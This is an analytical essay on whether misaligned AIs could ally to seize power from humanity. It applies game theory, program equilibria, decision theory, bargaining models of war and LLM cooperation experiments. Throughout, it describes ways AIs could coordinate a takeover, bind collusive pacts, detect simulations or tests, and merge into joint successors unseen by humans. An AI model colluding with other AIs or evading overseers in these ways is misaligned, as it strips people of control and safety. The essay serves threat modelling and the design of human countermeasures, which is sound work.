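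*Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that Karnofsky assumes the whole population of AIs can coordinate fluidly. He makes this assumption openly, asking readers to suppose that AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity and then considering whether they would win. He says only that they would have many ways to coordinate, such as emailing one another. Email alone would only let them exchange non-binding promises, like the prisoners'. His reply shows that a balance of power among owners doesn't protect humans from a coalition of AIs, but it doesn't show that such a coalition would form.

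A coalition could also weaken humanity's defences without openly attacking anyone. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, debates this with other researchers. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had argued that defensive technology, such as air filters and secure software, could stop the AI takeover in a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote. Abram Demski replies that AIs would be developing those defences, and that if the best AIs were all in the coalition, they could fail to build the ones that mattered or build them badly. Tom Davidson suggests separately asking human experts for the fifty most promising projects, and treating it as suspicious if the AI's list leaves out an excellent idea. Kokotajlo doubts that enough people would agree on what the omission meant.

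### Is dividing the universe a constant-sum game?

Critics of the argument point out that two AIs with different goals are also rivals. If each wants to rebuild the galaxy in its own way, every star one gets is lost to the other. Some critics conclude that the AIs are in a constant-sum game, where a pact can't benefit both players.

Whether they are right depends on what else could happen. Suppose either AI might end up with everything, or humans might shut both down. The table shows how much A values each outcome if its goals are unrelated to B's, and if they are the exact opposite of B's.

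| Outcome | Value to A if goals are unrelated | Value to A if goals are opposite |
|---|---|---|
| A gets everything | 1 | 1 |
| B gets everything | 0 | −1 |
| Humans shut both down | 0 | 0 |
| The AIs defeat humans, then toss a coin for everything | 0.5 | 0 |

An AI with unrelated goals prefers the coin toss to being shut down. It would accept even a 1% chance of winning, because B winning is no worse for it than being shut down. The same is true of B, so both gain from a pact. The game between them isn't constant-sum, since their payoffs add up to 1 if either wins and 0 if humans shut them down.

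If the two AIs have exactly opposite goals, A's possible gain from the toss cancels its possible loss. A then has no reason to make the pact, and humans could recruit it by offering it very little. Developers might try to create this situation by training one AI to maximise a quantity and another to minimise it. Reversing a training target is easy, but AIs may not acquire the goals they are trained to have, which is how the AIs in this argument became misaligned.

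In a better version of their objection, the critics expect one party to eventually become strong enough to overpower the rest and take everything. The outcome "humans shut both down" then means that humans win. The two AIs, A and B, and the humans are competing for one prize. If any two of them can defeat the third and then fight each other on equal terms, each ally has a 50% chance of the prize and the outsider has none. A therefore does equally well by joining B or the humans. Only one of the three possible alliances sets AIs against humans, and the payoffs don't favour it over the other two.

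If the contestants are unequal, A may even prefer the weaker partner, because it would be easier to defeat afterwards. Suppose A and the humans together would defeat B with probability 0.8, and A would then beat the humans with probability 0.9. Allying with the humans gives A a 72% chance of the prize, compared with 50% if it allies with B. The humans' own chance is 8%.

The AIs might also avoid a final fight by permanently dividing the resources among themselves. Fighting would destroy some of those resources, though critics answer that the losses from a war on Earth would be tiny compared with the value of a galaxy. An AI has a stronger reason to divide if it values each additional unit less than the last. If x units are worth √x to it, half of 100 units is worth about 7.1, whereas an even chance of getting all 100 is worth 5, so two such AIs would both choose to split. But if two parties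 can make a lasting division, three may be able to as well, and humans could be the third.

### Copies of one model

So far A has cared only about its own share, or has actively disliked B's. It might instead value what B receives. Let k be the value to A of a unit in B's hands, compared with a unit in its own. The joint seizure is then worth

0.8 × (50 + 50k) = 40(1 + k)

to A. With opposite goals, k is −1 and the seizure is worth nothing. With unrelated goals, k is 0 and the seizure is worth 40, as before. If A and B both want the same thing done with the resources, no matter which of them does it, k is 1 and the seizure is worth 80.

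Two copies of a paperclip-maximising model would be in this last position. Neither cares which copy makes the paperclips, so they have no reason to argue over how to divide what they take. Humans would have to pay A more than 80 units to inform, but paying more than 80 would leave them worse off. No payment would therefore benefit both sides, whereas payments between 40 and 80 would have done so when the AIs' goals were unrelated.

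*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* therefore counts instances as parts of a single AI if they work towards the same end. Karnofsky's 300 million workers are copies of one model, so if they share a goal, they are one AI by this definition and don't need to form a coalition in the usual sense.

However, copies need not share a goal in this way. Each copy might want itself to keep running or to receive a reward. Philosophers call such preferences indexical, because what they refer to depends on who has them. Two copies with the goal "keep me running" have identical code but want different things, like two people who both want the last seat on a train. For them k is 0, and a payment above 40 could again persuade one to inform on the other. Developers also adapt a single model to different jobs through further training, which could give the copies different goals. Nobody yet knows which kind of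 goal training would tend to produce in a misaligned AI.

### AIs from different developers

AIs from separate companies are less likely to share a goal, so they would have to agree on how to divide the resources, and humans might be able to offer one of them a better deal. A training mistake at one company would also be less likely to affect every AI.

But AIs from many different companies may still not be fully independent. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, Demski argues that even hundreds of leading developers would use similar methods and data. He adds that text from one AI has already ended up in another's training data and made the second act like the first. Similar training could make AIs go wrong in similar ways, or help them anticipate each other.

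Lukas Finnveden goes further in the same discussion. He thinks that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and "divide the spoils". Their goals could be entirely different, as long as humans stood in the way of them all. On this view, a variety of developers helps mainly by raising the chance that at least one builds an aligned AI. Kokotajlo thinks that is unlikely when companies are racing, because he expects the extra alignment work to put a careful company more than three months behind.

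### Humans as a partner

The argument assumes that every misaligned AI sees humans as an obstacle to remove. One commenter in the Kokotajlo discussion asks why an AI wouldn't side with humans instead. If three AIs overthrow humanity and split the reachable universe equally, each gets a third. An AI that helps humans defeat the other two might be able to ask for 80%. If the overthrow is certain to succeed, the AI should still side with humans if it thinks there is more than about a 42% chance that they will win together and that humans will honor the deal.

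Finnveden agrees that this is possible, but thinks humanity is unlikely to make a credible offer of that size. Thane Ruthenis objects that humans couldn't hold the AI to the bargain. Once it had defeated its rivals, it would have no use for humans and could take the remaining 20%. Humans could ask it for tools to verify its good faith, but a superintelligence could supply tools with flaws that humans wouldn't find.

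Ruthenis's objection is strong against a deal in which one AI fights a war on humanity's behalf, because that AI ends the war as the most powerful party. It is weaker if humans can still shut the AIs down and only want one AI to reveal what the others are planning, because the informer gains no new power over humans. As long as humans control the computers, electricity and weapons, AIs have reason both to fear them and to want them as allies. Once humans have lost that control, they are worth little as allies, but AIs also no longer need one another's help against them. The AIs might still want to stop humans from building a new AI with different goals.

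Some AIs might also side with humans. A critic replying to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* doubts that every AI would be completely misaligned. Partly aligned AIs would share some concern for humanity and could form a bloc based on it. The others would have only a coalition of convenience, which the critic compares to the Axis powers in the Second World War. But shared values only partly explain who fought on which side in that war. The Soviet Union, which did much of the fighting against Germany, began the war with a pact to divide Poland with it, and changed sides because Germany invaded.

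### How much the AIs want

An AI has reason to take part in a seizure only if it wants more than humans will let it have. Suppose an AI has no use for more than 5 units. The seizure gives it an 80% chance of getting those 5, so it would accept a guaranteed share of anything over 4 instead. If humans had to make this deal with each of twenty such AIs, they would give up just over 80 of their 100 units, but they could break up a pair by making the deal with only one of them.

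Another critic of the common-sense essay questions whether deployed AIs would pursue long-term plans at all. Engineers often build software services that handle one request and then forget it. An AI used like this might assess a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the strength of a building, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. It would have little opportunity to conspire. But this doesn't describe an AI that spends days on a project, keeps notes and works with other agents, and companies have strong commercial reasons to want that kind too.

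An AI with modest goals wouldn't start a takeover, so defenders of the argument can reply that the ambitious AIs are the ones that matter. But AIs with modest goals could still report a takeover plot, so a takeover that requires many AIs needs most of them to be ambitious, or at least to keep quiet.

### Who can predict whom

The last premise is that AIs can anticipate one another better than humans can anticipate them. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* illustrates this with three suspects whom the police question separately. Two are friends who know each other so well that each can guess the alibi the other will invent. Their stories match, but the third suspect's doesn't. The friends have no wish to harm him, but neither side can guess the other's story. According to the essay, superintelligences resemble the two friends because good reasoners converge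 on the same methods, and humans resemble the third suspect.

Christiano doubts that this would be true of early systems. He expects their inner workings to be so messy that AIs could understand each other only by observing behaviour, using the same kinds of tools and reasoning as humans. He accepts that reading code may matter eventually, but objects that Yudkowsky assumes, without argument, that possibilities from the distant future will arrive early enough to defeat the first schemes for using AIs safely.

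Humans have some advantages over another AI in predicting what an AI will do. A developer can inspect its model's parameters and run the model thousands of times in invented situations, while a rival company's AI usually can do neither. The premise that AIs can predict each other better than humans can is more plausible for copies of one model, since each can consider what it would do in the other's place. AIs from different developers are more likely to have separate interests, so they have more need to predict each other but less information to do it with.

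## How AIs could make an agreement binding

Two AIs may both want to seize the 100 units, and may even agree how to split them, but still be unable to rely on each other to keep the agreement. If the humans offer 60 units for informing, to be shared if both AIs inform, the AIs face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and promises alone won't solve it. The agreement will hold only if each AI's conduct depends on the other's and both can tell that it does.

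People usually solve this problem by bringing in a third party. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language models in games where everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted to defect. The recent models always defected when they played once with no outside help. Contracts and mediators increased cooperation the most. Under a contract, players pay each other according to what they do, while a mediator acts for every player that delegates its choice. Both need someone to carry out the terms. AIs plotting against humans couldn't take a broken contract to a human court, and an AI mediator might inform on them. Theorists have therefore looked for agreements that need no enforcer.

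### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit computer programs to act for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could gain by submitting a different program.

The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two copies of this program cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

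Tennenholtz's result applies well beyond this case. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. Very unequal divisions can meet this condition, so readable code can make a deal binding without determining which deal the AIs will make.

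An agreement that depends on matching text is fragile, however. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that two programs that cooperate only when their text matches will defect against each other if the same rule is written slightly differently in each. They compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. The text of AIs from two companies would almost never match.

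### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

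The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the reasoning seems circular, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which one occurs. It applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S.

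Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. That proof also yields a proof that the first FairBot cooperates and a proof that the second does.
3. Each FairBot is looking for exactly such a proof about the other, so each finds it and cooperates.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. This follows from the text of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it.
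5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.

Both searches succeed, so both programs cooperate. The two FairBots don't need to share a programming language or even a proof system. A practical version would search only for proofs up to some maximum length, and the result still holds if that maximum is large enough.

From a selfish player's point of view, FairBot's one weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could defect and get 5. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

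The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when it finds no proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) examined a reversed FairBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, although their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, because Löb's theorem supplies a proof of mutual defection. Against a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, the reversed program cooperates and FairBot defects. They proved these results with computer-checked mathematics instead of running the programs, because even a limited search through all possible proofs takes an impractical amount of computing.

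### Cooperation by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a method in 2019 that needs less computation. If two programs each ran the other to see what it does, they would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability e. Otherwise it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, one simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates outright and the chain ends. Every program in the chain then copies that cooperation. The chain contains 1/e runs on average, or 20 when e = 0.05.

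A program that always defects gets 5 when Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise. Cooperating would bring 3, so constant defection doesn't pay if

5e + (1 − e) ≤ 3,

which means that e is at most 0.5. A program that defects only some of the time is harder to deter. Suppose that e is 0.5 and the opponent cooperates half the time, choosing at random in every run. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the opponent averages 3.125, slightly more than 3. Ruling out every such mixture requires e to be no more than 1/3.

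Simulation works even if nobody understands the other program. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's simulation-based program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, so AIs from different designers would not have to agree on a method beforehand.

Simulations are harder to stop in larger groups. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so each run starts 2(1 − e) new ones on average. If e is below 0.5, that average exceeds one, and the simulations may multiply without end. Likewise, twenty AIs that each simulated the other nineteen would need e to be at least 18/19, or about 0.95. They would then cooperate almost every time without simulating anyone, so a defector would rarely be punished. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers,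 which determines when every simulation stops. They also describe a version without shared randomness that can sustain cooperation in some three-player games, but they prove that no simulation-based program can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can unless it has shared randomness. A common source of random numbers that all members trusted would therefore let a large conspiracy make more kinds of agreement, though it could make some without one.

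### Reasoning from similarity

Two copies of one model might cooperate without inspecting each other. Barasz and colleagues quote an old argument in which a player reasons that the other player is very similar and faces the same situation, so both will reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. The only possible payoffs are then 3 each or 1 each, so the player should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality".

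The match need not be perfect. Suppose the other player's choice will be the same as yours with probability p. If you cooperate, you expect 3p. If you defect, you expect p + 5(1 − p). Cooperation looks better when

3p > p + 5(1 − p),

so p must be above 5/7, or about 0.71. In the seizure example with a shared payment of 60, A would join if 40p is more than 30p + 60(1 − p), which requires p to exceed 6/7. If the humans raised the shared payment to 80, two informers would get 40 each, as much as two conspirators expect, and no degree of similarity would give A a reason to join.

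This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theorists reject it because A's choice has no effect on B's, even though it may be good evidence of what B will do. They therefore treat the chance r that B cooperates as the same whichever action A takes. A then expects 3r from cooperating and 1 + 4r from defecting, so defecting is always better by 1 + r.

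Defenders of cooperation answer that copies are a special case. Two AIs running the same code on the same input can't choose differently, so it makes little sense for one to treat the other's choice as fixed while weighing its own. Functional decision theory builds on this idea by treating both actions as results of a single computation. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but predicting collusion depends more on how AIs actually reason than on which side is right.

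Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested this on nine language models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). Before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, they told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its written reasoning it often treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but not at all at 100%. The models cooperated less when a game had more than two players. The paper also cites evaluations by the AI company Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential reasoning.

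The models were poor judges of whether a similarity score meant anything. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. In other trials, the models rated their own similarity after seeing each other's answers and explanations on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They earned 1.62 on average, where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. When the score measured how often their answers agreed, they earned 1.02. Models that cooperate on such weak grounds could probably form a pact easily, but a rival or a human could also trick them into cooperating by inventing a score.

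Similar AIs may also cooperate for reasons unrelated to decision theory. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, note that a model might value its copy's success for its own sake, share its copy's goals, or find the copy easy to predict. They suggest telling these motives apart by changing the incentives. A model that cares about the group itself should keep cooperating with a copy even when their rewards conflict, but one that cooperates because they share goals should stop. Giving two copies conflicting rewards might therefore not break up their pact if they care about the group itself.

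### Building a joint successor

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in 2009 that AIs could merge instead of relying on promises. Two AIs would jointly build a new machine, each watching the construction to check that the machine ran the code they had agreed on. They would then transfer everything they controlled to it and shut down, so neither could break the agreement. Dai adapted the idea from Tim Freeman, who had proposed that an AI could prove what code it runs by handing over to a replacement built under joint supervision.

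The new machine would need a goal that combines those of A and B. A simple candidate is a weighted sum,

w × (value to A) + (1 − w) × (value to B),

where w is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the machine has 100 units to divide and x units are worth √x to either AI. It gives each 50 if w is 0.5, but at w = 0.6 it gives A about 69 and B about 31. If each AI instead values every unit equally, then at w = 0.6 the machine gives A everything, since a unit adds 0.6 in A's hands and only 0.4 in B's. At w = 0.5 it has no reason to prefer any division to any other. AIs of this kind would have to write their shares into the goal directly.

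The weights also mean little until the AIs agree on a common scale. If A multiplies all its values by ten, its own choices stay the same, but its interests now count ten times as heavily in the sum. John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 avoids this problem. It selects the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get with no deal, and rescaling one party's values doesn't change the result. But it gives each AI a reason to improve, or exaggerate, what it could get without a deal.

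If A and B merge into a new machine, A no longer has to trust B to keep its word, but it has to make sure B has handed over everything. A hidden copy of B, with some computing power in reserve, could later work against the merged machine. A and B also have to make sure the machine has the intended goal. They could check the goal if they could write it as explicit code. If they had to train a neural network instead, they would face the same problem that their own makers failed to solve, and might end up with a successor that served neither of them. Humans might also notice the two AIs building the machine and moving their resources into it.

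### Whether neural networks could use these methods

The programs in these theorems are a few lines long. A large language model is an enormous collection of numbers, and even its makers can't use those numbers to work out what it will do in a new situation. Cooper and colleagues consider it difficult or impossible to prove things about such a network's output. Text matching would work for exact copies that could verify they were copies, but two instances of one model may still act differently if they receive different instructions.

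Simulation looks more promising because it doesn't require anyone to understand the network. But A needs B's parameters, the computing power to run them, and whatever B has read and remembered before choosing in order to simulate B faithfully. Instances of one model might get all this if they controlled the servers they run on, but an AI from a rival company usually wouldn't.

B must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real event, or it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real event. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each agent can change what it will do without changing what the other observes, letting them observe each other adds no new equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still defect. The theorem also applies when one AI tests another by sending it questions, if the other can recognise the tests. Human evaluators face the same difficulty,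 so an AI that can fool its makers' tests may find it harder to win the trust of other AIs by passing their tests.

Partial knowledge can still be enough if it reveals how an agent will act. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs that received only a signal about which program they faced. They varied how much uncertainty the signal removed and how sure a program had to be that it faced one it would want to cooperate with before it cooperated. When programs had to be 80% sure, a signal that removed 47% of the uncertainty left mutual defection as the only equilibrium. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. When programs had to be only 50% sure, the signal needed to remove just 14% or 7% of the uncertainty, depending on the type of signal. These thresholds apply to a small set of toy programs, and nobody knows where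 they would lie for language models. But they suggest that a small increase in what AIs know about each other could have a large effect on whether they cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues expect that interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, could help AIs reason about one another's behaviour. Humans want interpretability tools to detect whether an AI is plotting, but an AI with access to them could use them to check whether its partner means to keep a promise.

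AIs might also avoid the problem of opaque networks by writing short programs and letting the programs act for them. A and B could then read each other's programs even though neither could read the other's parameters. This binds them only if they give up the ability to act outside their programs. Otherwise, B's program might carry out its part of the seizure while B itself sends a message to the humans.

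### Experiments with visible programs

Language models can already read and write programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' descriptive names were removed, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced with meaningless characters. Conspirators would have to predict what a program will do when it is reading theirs, which is harder. Even if A could be 88% confident that B would stick to the seizure plan, joining would be worth 0.88 × 40 = 35.2 units to A, so a guaranteed payment of 36 would be enough to make A inform.

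Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. After every ten rounds, each agent could study its opponent's latest program and write a new one. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs read each other's code most in the first match and much less later, as the agents turned to simple rules that responded to earlier moves. The experiment is therefore limited evidence about a one-time seizure, since playing ten rounds against the same opponent can encourage cooperation even when neither agent sees the other's code.

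In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. Players in Glass's own game submit strategies in plain English instead of code. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides whether the first player splits a sum equally or takes it all. Among nine strategies, the seven that set conditions on sharing finished ahead of the two that always shared or always took. The winner shared with exactly those players who would share with it.

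When that strategy plays against a copy of itself, its rule allows both to share or both to take. FairBot relies on Löb's theorem to resolve the same circularity, whereas Glass's language model judged that both should share. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code, as a practical substitute for exact program equilibrium. Such an interpreter can recognise a cooperative strategy however it is written, but it can also misread one.

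In both Glass's game and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's, the researchers guaranteed that each player followed the strategy it submitted, though a player could hide a trick in the text. AIs planning a real seizure would have to provide that guarantee themselves, on computers that humans control.

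## How a coalition of AIs could fall apart over the division

A and B also have to agree on who gets what. Most of the examples so far gave each of them half of humanity's 100 units, but either could hold out for more, and after a successful seizure either could try to take the other's half. Political scientists have studied disputes like this to explain why wars happen even though fighting destroys things that both sides want, and both would do better to settle on terms that reflect the likely result.

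### The range of possible deals

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) set out the standard model. Suppose A and B have seized the 100 units and now dispute who owns them. A would win a fight for all of them with probability 0.6, and each side would use up the equivalent of 10 units in fighting. A therefore expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units from a fight, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 units leaves both better off than fighting.

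More generally, if A would win with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c and k as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

p − c and p + k.

This range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Fearon's result assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, but an AI that values x units at x² would. If the winner of a fight kept 90 units and the loser nothing, two such AIs would need about 70 and 57 units to prefer a fixed split to fighting. With only 100 units to share, no split would satisfy both.

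Similar reasoning applies before the seizure, when no deal means no seizure. If humans give each AI 10 units for honest work, each will join for any share above 12.5 units, since 0.8 × 12.5 = 10. They can then agree on any split that gives A between 12.5 and 87.5 units. If humans give each AI 35 units, neither will accept less than 43.75, and the range for A's share shrinks to between 43.75 and 56.25. A smaller misunderstanding could therefore prevent a deal when humans give the AIs more for honest work.

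### Private information

The range can disappear if both sides are optimistic. If A puts its own chance of winning a fight at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A wants at least 50 units and B at least 60. But each knows that the other may have information it lacks, so both could gain by comparing what they know. Fearon therefore argues that lack of information can't explain a war unless something also prevents the two sides from sharing it. In his account, the obstacle is that each side can get better terms by lying.

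The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 is one of his examples. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more than Russia did about Russia's weaknesses in the region and about the Japanese army's recent improvement. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it merely claimed to be strong, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

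A fight can also start when both sides agree on who would probably win. Suppose A knows it has a 60% chance of winning but doesn't know what a fight would cost B. A thinks there is a 60% chance that the cost is 30 units and a 40% chance that it is 10. B would settle for 10 units if its cost is 30, and for 30 units if its cost is 10. A can therefore demand 70 units and be sure of getting them, or demand 90 and risk a fight, from which it expects 50. Demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 units on average, so A does that and accepts a 40% chance of a fight. Asking B about its cost wouldn't help, because B would always claim the lower one.

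AIs may have plenty to hide from each other, such as spare copies or reserves of computing power. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to conflict between AIs and humans. He expects information failures to be common because AI capabilities are hard to measure and neural networks are hard to interpret. Both problems would also affect two AIs from different developers, and humans trying to outbid B for A's help.

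Uncertainty doesn't always prevent an alliance, though. Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026), in *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, study two players who fight a common adversary over separate sets of prizes. Each player spreads a limited budget across its own set. One player can sometimes gain by giving part of its budget to the other, because the adversary then moves resources towards the stronger recipient. The players know the relevant budgets only to within some factor. Even so, some games have gifts that would benefit both players in every case they consider possible, however large the factor is, and these games aren't isolated coincidences. The allies can also share out the prizes. In *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026), one player stops competing for some prizes and leaves them to its ally. Two AIs could likewise each take on different human defences without revealing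 everything they had. However, these models cover only the fight against the adversary, not what the allies do to each other after they win.

### Shifting power and first strikes

Some deals fail even when neither side is hiding information. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, share an income of 100 units a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but it is about to gain computing power that will raise this to 0.9. If B fights now, it expects 0.4 × 80 = 32 units a year. If it waits, A will refuse anything less than 0.9 × 80 = 72 units a year, which leaves B with at most 28. A could give B all 100 units this year to keep the peace, but B would still get at least 4 units less in every later year than it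 expects from fighting now. B therefore attacks now if its discount factor is above about 0.94.

A would like to promise B 32 units or more in later years, but will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. Powell's general condition is that war breaks out when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. In this example, if the players are very patient, war breaks out when A's chance of winning rises by more than 0.25.

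Two AIs might meet this condition more easily than two countries, since a software improvement or a new data centre could change their relative strength within weeks. A could prevent the war by giving B part of whatever was making A stronger, such as chips or a better training method, provided B could check that it had received everything. Fearon notes that rising states have an incentive to make such transfers, and interprets the old European custom of "compensation", in which states offset each other's gains, the same way.

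An advantage to striking first causes a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and A would win a fight for all of them with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did. If each would lose 10 units by fighting, A needs at least 65 units to hold back and B needs at least 45. That adds up to 110, so no division satisfies both. The prospect of future rounds can sustain cooperation between "grim" players, but it doesn't help here because a permanently eliminated victim can't retaliate.

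### Prizes that cannot be split

If only one party can have the prize, there may be no division that both prefer to fighting. Fearon mentions the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which triggered the Franco-Prussian War. For AIs, the prize might be sole command of a weapons network. Fearon thought such cases were rare because the parties can usually offer money or concessions on other matters. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done to allocate construction contracts.

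Powell argues that if A would win a fight with probability 0.6, the two sides can instead draw lots that give A the prize with the same probability. Because this avoids the damage of a fight, A expects 60 units instead of 50, and B expects 40 instead of 30. This also works for AIs that like gambling, since the draw gives them the same gamble without the damage. So there is a deal that both sides prefer to war even when nobody can split the prize, but the loser of the draw may reject the result and fight anyway. Powell concludes that indivisible prizes are another case of promises that the parties can't bind themselves to keep.

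### What superhuman skill would remove

More capable AIs might solve many of these problems. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that an AI could make a copy of itself for its rival's copy to inspect. The copies could then report only what the two sides need to reach a deal, so A could prove how strong it was without revealing its plan of attack. With agreements like those in the previous section, A could also bind itself not to exploit its future strength, or to accept the result of a lottery.

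But Clifton doubts these abilities would arrive in time. Early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. An AI that stopped to make itself more transparent might also fall behind a rival that didn't. Even much later, one AI's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that another could discover it only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power.

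Skill may not help when the AIs have to choose among many acceptable deals. Suppose A commits to refusing any share below 55 units, so that B can't bully it into accepting less. B makes the same commitment for the same reason, before learning of A's. Each would have preferred a 50–50 split to no deal, but both are now bound to reject it. This problem gets worse as the AIs become better able to make binding commitments. Clifton suggests a fallback in which each AI commits in advance to another round of bargaining if their first demands conflict, but the AIs would have to choose compatible fallbacks too.

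The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev might still have failed to settle the Cuban Missile Crisis. Two reasonable negotiators can have different ideas of fairness, such as equal shares or the largest total. They can also start with different assumptions about whether a threat is a bluff, and greater intelligence doesn't determine a single correct starting assumption. Trying to agree on a method for resolving these differences creates a new dispute, because each method favours one of them.

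Some evidence suggests that people's backgrounds affect what they consider a fair split. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In research cited by the Center on Long-Term Risk, average offers by Western students usually fell between 42% and 48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Separately trained AIs might also differ in what they consider fair. The Center notes that random differences at the start of training can produce incompatible rules even when two developers use the same procedure. Copies of one model are more likely to share an idea of fairness.

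Humans still cannot count on the AIs to quarrel. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether war breaks out in a given case. A and B could therefore disagree about their strength, be unable to make binding promises, and still happen to settle on 50 units each.

### Three parties and a majority

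So far A and B have bargained only with each other. When humans are still strong enough to affect the outcome, there are three parties, and any two may be able to impose terms on the third. The simplest model of this situation is the majority game, in which three players divide 100 units and any two can decide the division.

Suppose A and B agree to take 50 units each and leave humans with nothing. Humans can offer A 60 units and keep 40, which leaves both better off. B, now left with nothing, can offer humans 50 and keep 50. A can then make another offer, and so on. No division is stable, because at least one player always gets something, and the other two can take that share and divide it between them. In a stable division, every pair would already have all 100 units. Adding up the three pairs counts each player twice, so the players would need 150 units in total, and there are only 100.

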